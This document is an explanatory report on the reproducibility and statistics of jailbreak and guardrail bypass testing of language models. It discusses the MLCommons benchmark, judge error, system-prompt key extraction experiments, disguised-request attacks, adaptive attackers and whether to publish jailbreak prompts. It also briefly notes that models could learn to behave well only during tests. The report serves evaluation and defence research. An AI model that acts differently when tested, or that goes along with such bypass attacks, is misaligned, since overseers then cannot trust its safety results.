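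Sometimes the model itself becomes unavailable. The provider of Gemini 2.0 Flash deprecated it before Zhang and colleagues could rerun two of their conditions with the corrected harness, so those two results remain uncorrected. Using an open model through a hosting company carries a similar risk. Maple and colleagues selected ten open models for the MLCommons benchmark but tested only eight, because the host, Together AI, changed its catalogue shortly after the selection. Anyone with enough hardware could still run the missing two, which is not true of a retired closed model.

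Terms of service can prevent a test from being repeated, or even from being run in the first place. To avoid breaching such terms, Monteuuis and colleagues attacked only open models and didn't use GPT-5.2 as a judge. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly because of such terms and partly because a provider might retain the benchmark's secret prompts. Zhang and colleagues did test hosted models. Still, some of the most carefully specified tests provide no direct evidence about the commercial products that many people use.

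### How much results drift

Zhang and colleagues collected 18 of their conditions on more than one day under the same configuration. Nearly all their conditions had 100 prompts, and the target's temperature was always zero. The difference between the highest and lowest ASR for each repeated condition ranged from 0 to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2, and was 6 points or less for about nine in ten of them. They hadn't planned these repeats as a study of drift and didn't repeat every condition.

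The spread combines provider updates with the ordinary variation described in the section on repetition. A planned repeat by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much results can vary without an update. They collected 32 conditions a second time on two open models that they ran themselves, so no provider could have altered the target. They then calculated 12 differences in ASR between pairs of conditions. The median difference changed by 3 points between the two rounds, but one fell from 23 points to 10. The repeat isn't directly comparable with the spread, because a difference between two rates varies more than a single rate and the judge was a hosted model. Even so, a 10-point change between two dates is weak evidence that a provider updated anything. Testers can get better evidence by running the test several times on each date and checking whether the two sets of results overlap.

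One finding did change within months. In early 2026, disguised requests succeeded less often in images than in text, even without a defence. When Zhang and colleagues collected new data in August, the gap had closed on average, which they consider consistent with safety updates by the providers. Results still varied by model and disguise, with success rates in the eight August comparisons ranging from 13 points lower with an image to 4 points higher. A developer who had relied on the earlier result to decide which channel needed more protection would have been using outdated information.

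Poor records can make results appear to drift far more than they really do. When Zhang and colleagues first grouped their runs by the recorded defence settings, some conditions seemed to have drifted by 43, 44 and 51 points. In some cases, a group mixed runs with and without an extra safety message in the system prompt, because the software stored that message in a different field. In others, two processing steps had the same name, but one put the request only in the image and the other put it in both the image and the text. After the researchers separated these conditions, no spread exceeded 10 points.

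### What 72 security papers left out

Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 that they identified as relying on language models for security research. They looked for nine pitfalls, from unsafe training data to vague model names. Two of the 15 reviewers read each paper separately, then discussed their disagreements and referred only 25 of the 648 ratings to a larger group. Average agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the counts depend on judgement.

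Six of the pitfalls directly affect bypass tests:

| Pitfall | Papers clearly affected | Including partly or probably affected | Papers among these that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 53 | 62 | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 15 | 47 | 10 |
| Findings extended to untested models | 14 | 34 | 5 |
| Input too long for the model's context window | 14 | 24 | 10 |
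| Same prompt for every model, or a prompt too vague for the task | 13 | 23 | 5 |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 8 | 15 | 9 |

Each of the 72 papers in the survey had at least one pitfall. This is less surprising than it sounds, because 62 gave vague model details and researchers can't always avoid the other pitfalls. For example, nobody outside a company can check whether its secret training data contained a public test set. Only 38 of the papers study the security or safety of language models themselves. The rest use models for tasks such as finding software bugs, so the survey doesn't measure how common these pitfalls are in bypass tests. The most useful finding is that none of the 62 papers mentioned this vagueness as a limitation, although a version number and a date are among the easiest things to report.

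To find out how much the missing details matter, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in models' system prompts, told the models to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. A paper that identified the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. Three snapshots of GPT-4o leaked the key in between 0.1% and 1.0% of attempts. These results show that snapshots can differ a lot, but not how much a bypass rate would change, because leaking a key is different from giving harmful instructions.

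They also repeated a published experiment in which GPT-4 labels social media posts as hateful or not, a task similar to a guard classifier's. The original paper named the model only as "GPT-4", but one snapshot found 82% of the hateful posts and another found 41%. GPT-4.1, which they also tested, found 62%. The snapshot with the lowest detection rate raised the fewest false alarms relative to its detections, so it probably applied a stricter definition of hate.

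For open models, testers may need to record the exact copy they used as well as the version number. Many people run quantised copies, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In copies of CodeLlama 7B from the distributor Ollama, the model leaked the key in 70% of attempts at 2 bits and 15% at 4 bits, while a 4-bit copy from another source, TheBloke, leaked it in 58%. Heavier quantisation doesn't always increase leaks. Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 7B leaked the key less often than the unquantised model (1.6% against 6.1%), although Evertz and colleagues suggest that heavy quantisation makes models more vulnerable. A later tester therefore can't correct for the effect of quantisation without knowing which copy the first team used.

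In another case study, Evertz and colleagues examined context truncation in models that look for security flaws in code. About half of the flawed functions in three public collections had more than 512 tokens, and eight of the 15 papers on this task used at least one model that could read no more than that. In one real case, the faulty line came after the cutoff, so the model could not have detected it. They didn't measure how much accuracy the models lost, and they studied code rather than harmful requests. But a guard classifier with a short window can miss text in the same way, as the section on context length explained. A report should therefore give the window size and the number of inputs that exceeded it.

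### The MLCommons protocol

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is one of the most fully described bypass tests, but its description still leaves out a lot. Its main result was that the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points.

Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 public prompts to 12 systems. They kept the prompts that drew at least two unsafe responses, ranked them by how many systems responded safely, and took the top 75 in each of eleven categories of harm. Two people then chose 24 per category, preferring short, direct prompts that were easy to disguise. This procedure selects requests that most systems refuse and some answer, so a disguise can still change the results. Because the prompts were selected this way, 11.08% does not estimate how often these systems respond unsafely to harmful requests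 in general.

They also chose the systems by rule. They ranked the open chat models in Together AI's catalogue by the previous month's Hugging Face downloads, separately for models above and below 31 billion parameters, and took at most one model per company in each size class. Another team with the same dated lists should make the same selection.

For the disguises, the researchers tried several configurations of each attack on about 15 separate prompts and three models, then kept the most successful configurations. They sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and suggest that different definitions of success, newer models and different settings may be why. They implemented twelve attacks but reported eleven, because the judge couldn't assess one properly.

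After the test, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eight systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to write the prompts for one attack and to select the attack configurations. Its result may therefore look worse than it should. Because they had recorded which model generated each attack, they could calculate the largest possible effect of Qwen's help with the prompts. If that attack had succeeded every time, leaving it out would lower the system's unsafe rate R by (1 − R)/10, or 6 percentage points at a rate of 40%.

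Maple and colleagues describe the generation settings in much less detail. They used the same settings for the plain and disguised versions of each request and recorded the sampling settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates, but they don't publish the values. A reader doesn't know the temperature, whether there was a system prompt, or how long the responses could be. The length limit alone can change a verdict. JailbreakBench stops responses at 150 tokens by default, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 4,096 in most runs, so harmful details after a long introduction could appear in one test and not in the other.

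### The judge and the negative gaps

The benchmark's judge is a group of language models that score each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it provides useful help. For most categories, a score of 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response can count as unsafe because it endorses a crime, even if it contains no instructions.

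Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 human-labelled responses. Nine people labelled 40 of them and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88) but less well on the two scores (0.54 and 0.63). One person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses would produce an unsafe rate of about 37.9% even if every response were safe, yet the benchmark's rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the main test, perhaps because more of the responses were plain refusals. Using the published error rates in the correction formula from the section on judges would give a negative rate of unsafe responses.

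The judge's error rate may also differ between plain and disguised requests. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses to plain requests and 10% of safe responses to disguised ones. The measured gap would then be almost 5 points even if the disguises had no effect. The 859 responses came from disguised requests, so they can't show how large this difference is.

Maple and colleagues give no margins of error and warn that the unsafe rates are not precise. The percentages for plain requests are consistent with one response per request from each system. For example, the lowest rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, is 3 of 192 responses. For a single system, an unsafe rate of 11% on the 264 plain requests has a sampling error of roughly 4 points either way, so the 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B could be due to chance.

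Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were the three systems with negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. As noted at the start, robustness, confusion and judge error are all possible explanations, and averaging across attack types makes the gaps even harder to interpret. Across all systems, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while several other types did so only 12% to 15% of the time. A system could respond unsafely to 11% of plain requests, 40% of requests under one attack and 5% under each of the other ten. Its average under attack would be about 8%, for a gap of −3 points, even though an attacker using the most effective attack would succeed 40% of the time. MLCommons doesn't publish results for each system by type of attack, so readers can't check whether this happened with the three systems.

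The gap also differed by system size. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems. If all eight systems count equally, it must have averaged slightly below zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues consider this difference preliminary because they tested so few systems. They also caution against comparing the new gap with the 19.8 points from version 0.5, which used different systems, requests, attacks and judges.

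### Publishing the prompts or withholding them

A test is easiest to repeat if the original team publishes every prompt, but published prompts also help attackers. Chao et al. and Maple et al. made opposite decisions about whether to publish their prompts.

Chao and colleagues published their jailbreak prompts along with the responses and verdicts. Many attacks produce new prompts each time they run, so without the originals a later team can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or from different prompts. Chao and colleagues argue that publication adds little risk, because the code for most attacks was already public and search engines could find most of the information requested. Developers can also use the prompts to train safer models. The argument about search engines seems reasonable for the 100 requests and the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models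 become able to offer more help than a web page.

Maple and colleagues withhold the disguised prompts, the attack code and the details of the judge. They argue that ready-made prompts make misuse easier, especially against open models, which nobody can patch centrally. They also want to stop developers from training on the test or tuning a model to satisfy the judge. Because nobody can take back a publication, they base each decision about what to release on the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

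Evidence on training supports part of their concern. When Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a program that detects software flaws, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who trained on published jailbreaks could likewise lower the ASR on those prompts without making the model more robust to others. But publication doesn't always have this effect. Evertz and colleagues also asked seven models to complete 100 messages from a public collection of flawed code, and none of the models reproduced any of them.

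Publication can also lead a provider to change a hosted system before anyone repeats the test. Chao and colleagues sent their prompts to leading AI companies before releasing them, which was responsible but gave the companies a chance to block them. Published prompts therefore make it easy to repeat a test on a stored open model, but repeating it on a hosted model may show only that the provider has blocked those particular prompts.

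As a compromise, MLCommons keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A reviewer from outside MLCommons would provide stronger assurance. An audit of stored records can reveal errors in scoring and arithmetic, but only a new run can show whether the systems would respond the same way again.

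Zhang and colleagues publish more than MLCommons does. They release their prompts, code and the verdict on every response, so anyone can recalculate their results without querying a model. They share the harmful responses only with researchers who ask. They had less reason than MLCommons to keep their prompts secret, since the prompts came from public collections and published attack methods.

There is a good case for withholding new attack prompts and a reasonable one for withholding the judge's instructions. But MLCommons could publish the target's temperature, system prompt and response limit without giving up its protection against misuse, because these settings would help other testers far more than attackers.

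MLCommons has a better reason for withholding each system's results by category of harm. With only 24 requests per category and a judge of uncertain accuracy, those results would be unreliable. A member organisation proposed publishing such sensitive figures only with margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that publishing individual systems' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to publish those results later. For weapons of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing only the combined results for all systems.

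### Choosing a checklist

Monteuuis and colleagues propose that every paper should report three things: how many harmful verdicts a prompt needed during the search for a jailbreak, how many it needed in the final scoring, and the judge's temperature in the final scoring. For attacks that repeatedly sample variants, they add the judge's temperature during the search. In their conclusion, they also ask for confidence intervals. They consider reporting the target's temperature and the seed good practice but not essential.

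That advice works for ranking attacks (see the section on repetition), but not for reproducing a specific attack success rate (ASR). Changing only the seed moved the ASR by up to 20 percentage points in most setups and by 50 in one, and reporting both values takes one line. The list also omits the exact model version. Two teams could report every required item for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and still test snapshots as different as the two that leaked the key at rates of 4.6% and 16.1%.

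Evertz and colleagues cover how to identify the model better. They ask for the version, the access method and the date, and for open models also the repository link, the commit ID and any further training. They also ask for the prompt format, quantisation, decoding settings and any processing of the output, and for a human check of labels from a language model. But they don't ask for the number of attempts or the counting rule. The record of a bypass test needs the items from both lists, plus the plain-request baseline that the MLCommons benchmark includes.

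A checklist also works better if software fills it in during the run. With each result, Zhang and colleagues store the code version, the target's settings, the judge, the benchmark, the range of prompts and a hash of the judge's configuration. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. A team that has to keep its prompts secret could publish a hash of the prompt file, and an auditor could later confirm that the file is the one the team used in the original test.

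The table combines these recommendations with the settings from earlier sections:

| What to record | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model snapshot or commit ID, quantisation, source of the files, serving software and hardware | Two versions under one name can have very different rates |
| Provider, access method, and dates of the first and last attempts | Hosted models and filters can change without notice |
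| Full system prompt and chat template | Both can change how often the model refuses |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, reasoning effort and response limit, with a note of any setting the provider ignored | The settings a tester sends may differ from those the model uses |
| Each filter's version, threshold, categories and policy, and the text or media it received | A filter can fail because it never received the harmful part |
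| Plain requests, how the team chose them, and the disguised prompts or a hash of them | A different set of requests gives a different rate |
| Input channel, context length, number of turns, and how often the system cut the input | Each can change what the model and filters process |
| Attempts per request, stopping rule, counting rule, and effort spent searching for each jailbreak | Without these, a one-attempt rate can pass for an any-of-K rate |
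| Judge's version, instructions, temperature and number of verdicts, with error rates on human-labelled responses from the same test | A change of judge can look like a change in the guardrail |
| Every response with its verdict, including empty responses and error messages | Another team can rescore the responses and separate blocks from refusals |
| Results for plain harmful requests and for harmless ones | They show what the disguise added and whether the system refuses too much |
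| Several repeats on the same date, with the spread of results | A later change means little unless it exceeds ordinary variation |
| Excluded attacks, missing systems, and any model that both helped build the test and took it | These choices can bias the result |
| Withheld material, the reason for withholding it, and who may inspect it | A reader can tell which claims an outsider could check |

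## What can a few tested configurations show about general robustness?

A few tested configurations can prove that a guardrail fails and give an estimate of how often it fails under the test conditions, but they can't prove that it is robust in general. How far a result applies beyond the tested cases depends mostly on how the tester chose those cases.

### Existence, rate and general claims

People use bypass tests to support three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that the system can produce a certain kind of harmful content. A rate claim is that the system does so in, say, 10% of attempts under stated conditions. A general claim is that the guardrail is robust, even to requests, attacks and settings outside the test.

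One failure shows that the system can produce content its guardrails should block, as long as a person has read the response and the failure happens again when the tester repeats the attempt. Reading the response rules out an error by the judge, and repeating the attempt makes a logging error unlikely. One failure shows very little about how often the system fails.

No finite set of tests can prove that a guardrail is robust in general, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited and an untested one might get through.

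### How precise is a measured rate?

Suppose a tester makes one attempt at each of 50 requests and 5 succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, but another 50 requests from the same population could easily give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

interval = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured bypass rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 5 bypasses in 50 requests, the interval is about 4% to 21%. For another guardrail with 8 bypasses in 50, it is about 8% to 29%, so this test can't show which guardrail is better.

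When no attempt succeeds, an upper bound is more useful:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 independent bypass attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. A test with no successes in 300 trials therefore can't rule out that a user who scripts repeated attempts would usually succeed.

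Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, should change a reader's beliefs about the true failure rate. A test with 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, has a 0.5% chance of finding no failures if the true rate is 1%, and a 7.4% chance if it is 0.5%. A clean result is therefore 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. For true rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate and barely helps to distinguish the two.

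Public benchmarks are far too small to detect rare harms reliably. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 299 independent trials if the true failure rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 300,000 if it is 0.001%.

Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when harm is fairly common. The arithmetic is right but easy to misunderstand. Over 520 requests, a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than either, so, like a clean result, it favours the lower rate. But it still proves that the system can fail, which no clean result can rule out.

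### When 1,000 responses count as 95

These formulas assume independent trials. Responses to one request are usually not independent, because requests differ in difficulty. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of responses and m is the number per request. The correlation ρ is 1 if verdicts on the same request always agree, and 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different requests. In the earlier example of two sets of 100 requests, ρ is 1 for the set in which 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, and 0 for the set in which every request succeeds with probability 0.2.

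With 20 responses to each of 50 requests and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 1,000 responses are worth about 95 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the interval widens by the square root of the divisor, which is 3.2 here. If 100 of the 1,000 responses are successes, a tester who ignores the correlation will report an interval of 8% to 12%, but the corrected interval is roughly 5% to 18%. A single response to each of the 50 requests gave 4% to 21% for the same measured rate, so the 950 extra responses narrowed the interval only slightly.

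More responses per request wouldn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of responses per request can never exceed 1/ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the limit is 2, so 50 requests can never be worth more than 100 independent responses. The tester would learn far more from 1,000 requests with one response each.

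Correlations this high occur in practice. Larsen's published averages imply a correlation of at least about 0.6 in whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses across responses to the same request. The model's 17,520 responses therefore estimate its refusal rate no more precisely than about 1,400 independent ones would. Larsen sensibly bases the intervals for flip rates on the 876 requests instead of the responses. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, a correlation of 0.258 made 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. Repeated verdicts from a model acting as judge can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error*, ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

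Requests can also form clusters, such as when a benchmark's makers write 25 of them from one template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which estimate from the data how clustering affects uncertainty, so the tester doesn't have to assume a correlation. The correction matters for claims about new requests. A developer who only wants to know whether an update fixed 50 particular requests does benefit from many responses to each.

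Reports should therefore state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.3% to 3.1%) but not how often a user would get such a response.

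### Configurations are a sample too

A tester also samples configurations, usually without treating them as a sample. Suppose a system has five settings (system prompt, temperature, context length, input channel and filter threshold) with four levels each, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testing every one with 100 requests would take 102,400 attempts, so the tester picks 12 combinations.

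If the tester draws the 12 combinations at random and none fails, the formula for clean results applies with n = 12. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 22% of all combinations, or roughly 225, could still fail the same test. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 clean draws.

Twelve configurations picked by hand don't support any such bound, because they may all share a setting that affects the result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested one attack against Llama 3.1 8B with two parameters at six levels each, sending 100 requests in each of the 36 configurations. No request succeeded in 24 of the configurations, all of which set the same parameter to one of its four lowest levels. A tester who stayed within that range could have covered two thirds of the configurations and reported an ASR of zero.

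The other 12 configurations had rates from 1% to 17%, and 43 of the 100 requests succeeded in at least one of them. A random draw of 12 from the 36 would have included none of the failing configurations only about 0.2% of the time. Even a random draw covers only the settings on the tester's list, so it puts no bound on the rate for a language or system prompt not on that list.

### Settings that interact

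Many testers start from one configuration and change a single setting at a time. This works if each setting has the same effect whatever the others are. Four configurations from the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B show what can go wrong:

| | Parameter B at its lowest level | Parameter B one level higher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter A at its second-highest level | 6% | 5% |
| Parameter A at its highest level | 1% | 17% |

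Raising both A and B increased the ASR from 6% to 17%, although raising B alone lowered it by 1 percentage point and raising A alone lowered it by 5. If the two effects simply added up, raising both would have brought the rate to zero. A tester who tried only the starting point and the two single changes would conclude that the starting point was the most dangerous configuration. The increase is probably not due to chance, because the next two levels of B gave 17% and 13% when A was at its highest.

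Ordinary settings also interact. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested attacks on a model under several personas and temperatures. With one attack, the differences in success rate between personas were largest at temperature zero and shrank as the temperature rose, while with another they were small at zero and grew. A persona's effect at one temperature is therefore a poor guide to its effect at another.

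### Choosing which configurations to test

A random draw is best when the tester wants to bound the share of configurations that fail. It is less useful for finding the cause of a failure, because 12 random configurations may not include the pair of settings responsible.

A factorial design tests every combination of a few chosen levels. With two levels for each of the five settings, this takes 32 configurations. Each level of a setting appears in 16 of them, so the tester can estimate the setting's effect from all the data and check for interactions. If 32 configurations are too many or two levels are too few, an orthogonal array can pair every level of each setting with every level of each other setting in only 16 configurations, even with four levels per setting. This would include any failure that depends on two particular levels, but it could miss one that requires three.

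In a risk-weighted design, the tester focuses on configurations that many people use or where a failure would do the most harm. Suppose 90% of a system's traffic goes through a configuration with an ASR of 1%, and 10% through one with an ASR of 30%. The plain average is 15.5%, but the traffic-weighted average is 3.9%. The weighted figure describes the deployment better if attacks are spread across configurations in the same way as traffic. However, the weights are guesses about future use.

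A developer might combine these designs by testing every configuration now in use, adding an orthogonal array to look for interactions, and reserving some tests for randomly drawn configurations. The developer would need to report each set of results separately, because only the random draws support a bound.

### Average and worst-case rates

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* compares three ways to summarise the same results. The table covers two attacks, the first with nine configurations and the second with 36, each tested on 100 requests:

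| Target model | Configurations | Average ASR | Highest ASR of any configuration | Requests that succeeded in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The average success rate across configurations describes an attacker who picks one at random. A real attacker can keep whichever configuration works, so the average can greatly understate the risk. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker using the best single configuration would succeed on 17% of a fixed list of requests, and one who tried all 36 configurations would succeed on 43%.

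The highest of many measured rates is partly due to chance. If 12 configurations all have a true ASR of 20% and the tester sends 50 requests in each, the highest measured rate will typically be close to 30%. A tester should therefore run the worst configuration again on new requests. More attempts per request are enough to raise the figure in the last column, and the paper doesn't compare it with repeating one configuration 36 times. An untested configuration may also be worse than any in the test.

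The right summary depends on who controls each setting. A user of a hosted product can choose the wording, the length, the input channel and the number of attempts. The operator chooses the system prompt and the filter threshold. A sensible report would give the worst case over the settings an attacker controls, for each configuration the operator deploys. Someone who downloads an open model controls every setting, so the worst case for that model would cover all of them.

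Fixed sets of prompts also understate what such attackers can do, because the prompts predate the test and were often written for a different model, while an attacker can study the refusals and change approach. Beyer and colleagues cite attacks tailored to particular models that reached very high success rates. They also cite a defence that resisted attacks similar to those in its training but remained vulnerable to a different kind.

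Kaur points out that when an adaptive attacker sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous response, they count as one trial because they depend on each other. If the attack fails, the strength of the evidence that the system is acceptable depends on how often the same attacker breaks unsafe systems and acceptable ones. For example, if a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new system raises the odds that the system is acceptable ninefold. If the team breaks 85% of acceptable systems instead, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Measuring how often a team breaks unsafe systems requires a system already known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never publish this rate.

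### The argument that safety evaluations lack robustness

Beyer and colleagues argue that small errors at every stage of testing add up until researchers often can't tell which attacks and defences work. They compare this to research on image recognition, where faulty evaluations made many published defences look effective, but the defences soon failed. Language models are harder to test than image classifiers because attacks take more computation and no precise rule determines whether a text is harmful.

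The first stage examined is the choice of requests. Common collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use a subset of as few as 40 or 50 without explaining how they picked it. Many requests are short, repetitive and in English.

The next stage is running the attacks, where a single invisible whitespace token at the start of the response changed one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 63% to 91%. Papers also give attacks different budgets. The responses are then judged. In a comparison of two popular judges on more than 5 million responses, the gap between them varied widely by attack and model.

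Their best example combines a small sample with a doubtful judge. OpenAI had reported that its reasoning model o1 was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Public test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chance of so large a gap if the models were equal |
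|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 12% |
| Harmful requests handled safely, human judges | 92% | 90% | 38% |

The automated judge had scored Claude's responses too harshly, and most of o1's apparent lead disappeared when people judged them. These public tests alone would not support the claim that o1 was better in both respects, but Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal tests do support it.

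Beyer and colleagues recommend larger and better collections of requests, with a small fixed subset for quick experiments and the full set for main results. New held-out requests should appear regularly so that developers can't train on all of them. Researchers should report uncertainty, document details such as chat templates and quantisation, and compare attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. They should also sample several responses under realistic settings, use more than one judge, check about 100 verdicts by hand, and report refusals of harmless requests. Because researchers have little incentive to do this extra work, Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that omit it.

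### The case for imperfect tests

The same paper sets out the opposing case. Large tests require so much computation that making them mandatory would exclude many university researchers. One common attack needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each request. A carefully chosen set of 100 questions can predict a model's score on a knowledge test of more than 15,000. Judges are imperfect, but they keep improving, and nothing else works at this scale. Image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticised its standard metrics. Because models could learn to behave well only during tests, some researchers might do better to study their inner workings.

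The argument about cost is a good one for early experiments. The 100-question example is less convincing for safety because those questions were chosen to predict an average score, and a subset that does this well can still leave out the few requests on which a guardrail fails. The argument from progress assumes that imperfect tests still rank systems correctly, and several studies have checked whether rankings stay the same when the test changes.

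Some results hold when the test configuration changes. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of models in Bengali, had a second judge re-score all 15,822 responses. The overall attack success rate changed from 53.6% to 50.0%, but the order of the models stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order). The modified training in *Mission Impossible*, described earlier, also stayed ahead with and without a system prompt.

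In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used one judge model to score six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. The judge was given 12 instructions that defined harm in the same way but were worded differently. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instruction, but it ranked last under all 12. On average, two instructions ranked about 94% of model pairs in the same order.

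The disagreements were mostly between models with similar rates. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the instruction in 84% of the resamples. The results support a stable ranking only at the bottom, although the paper describes both ends as stable. MiniMax M2 was safest or tied for safest under all 12 instructions, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 depended on the instruction in about half of the resamples.

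Other rankings have changed much more. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order of two attacks by changing how many responses each could collect. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared two judges on 16 small models. Changing how ambiguous responses counted moved models an average of 7.4 places with one judge and 4.5 with the other. The judges agreed on at least three quarters of the responses, so fairly high agreement on individual verdicts doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

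These results support using imperfect tests to find faults and to separate systems that differ widely on the same kind of harm, but not to rank systems with similar scores, as many leaderboards do. They also don't show that a system that does well on one safety test will do well on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks for different risks and found that the rankings agreed no more than random orders would. Three of the benchmarks probably used only about 50 cases per model, so noise may have hidden some agreement. Still, buyers would have had no good reason to expect the safest model on one of these benchmarks to be the safest on the other three.
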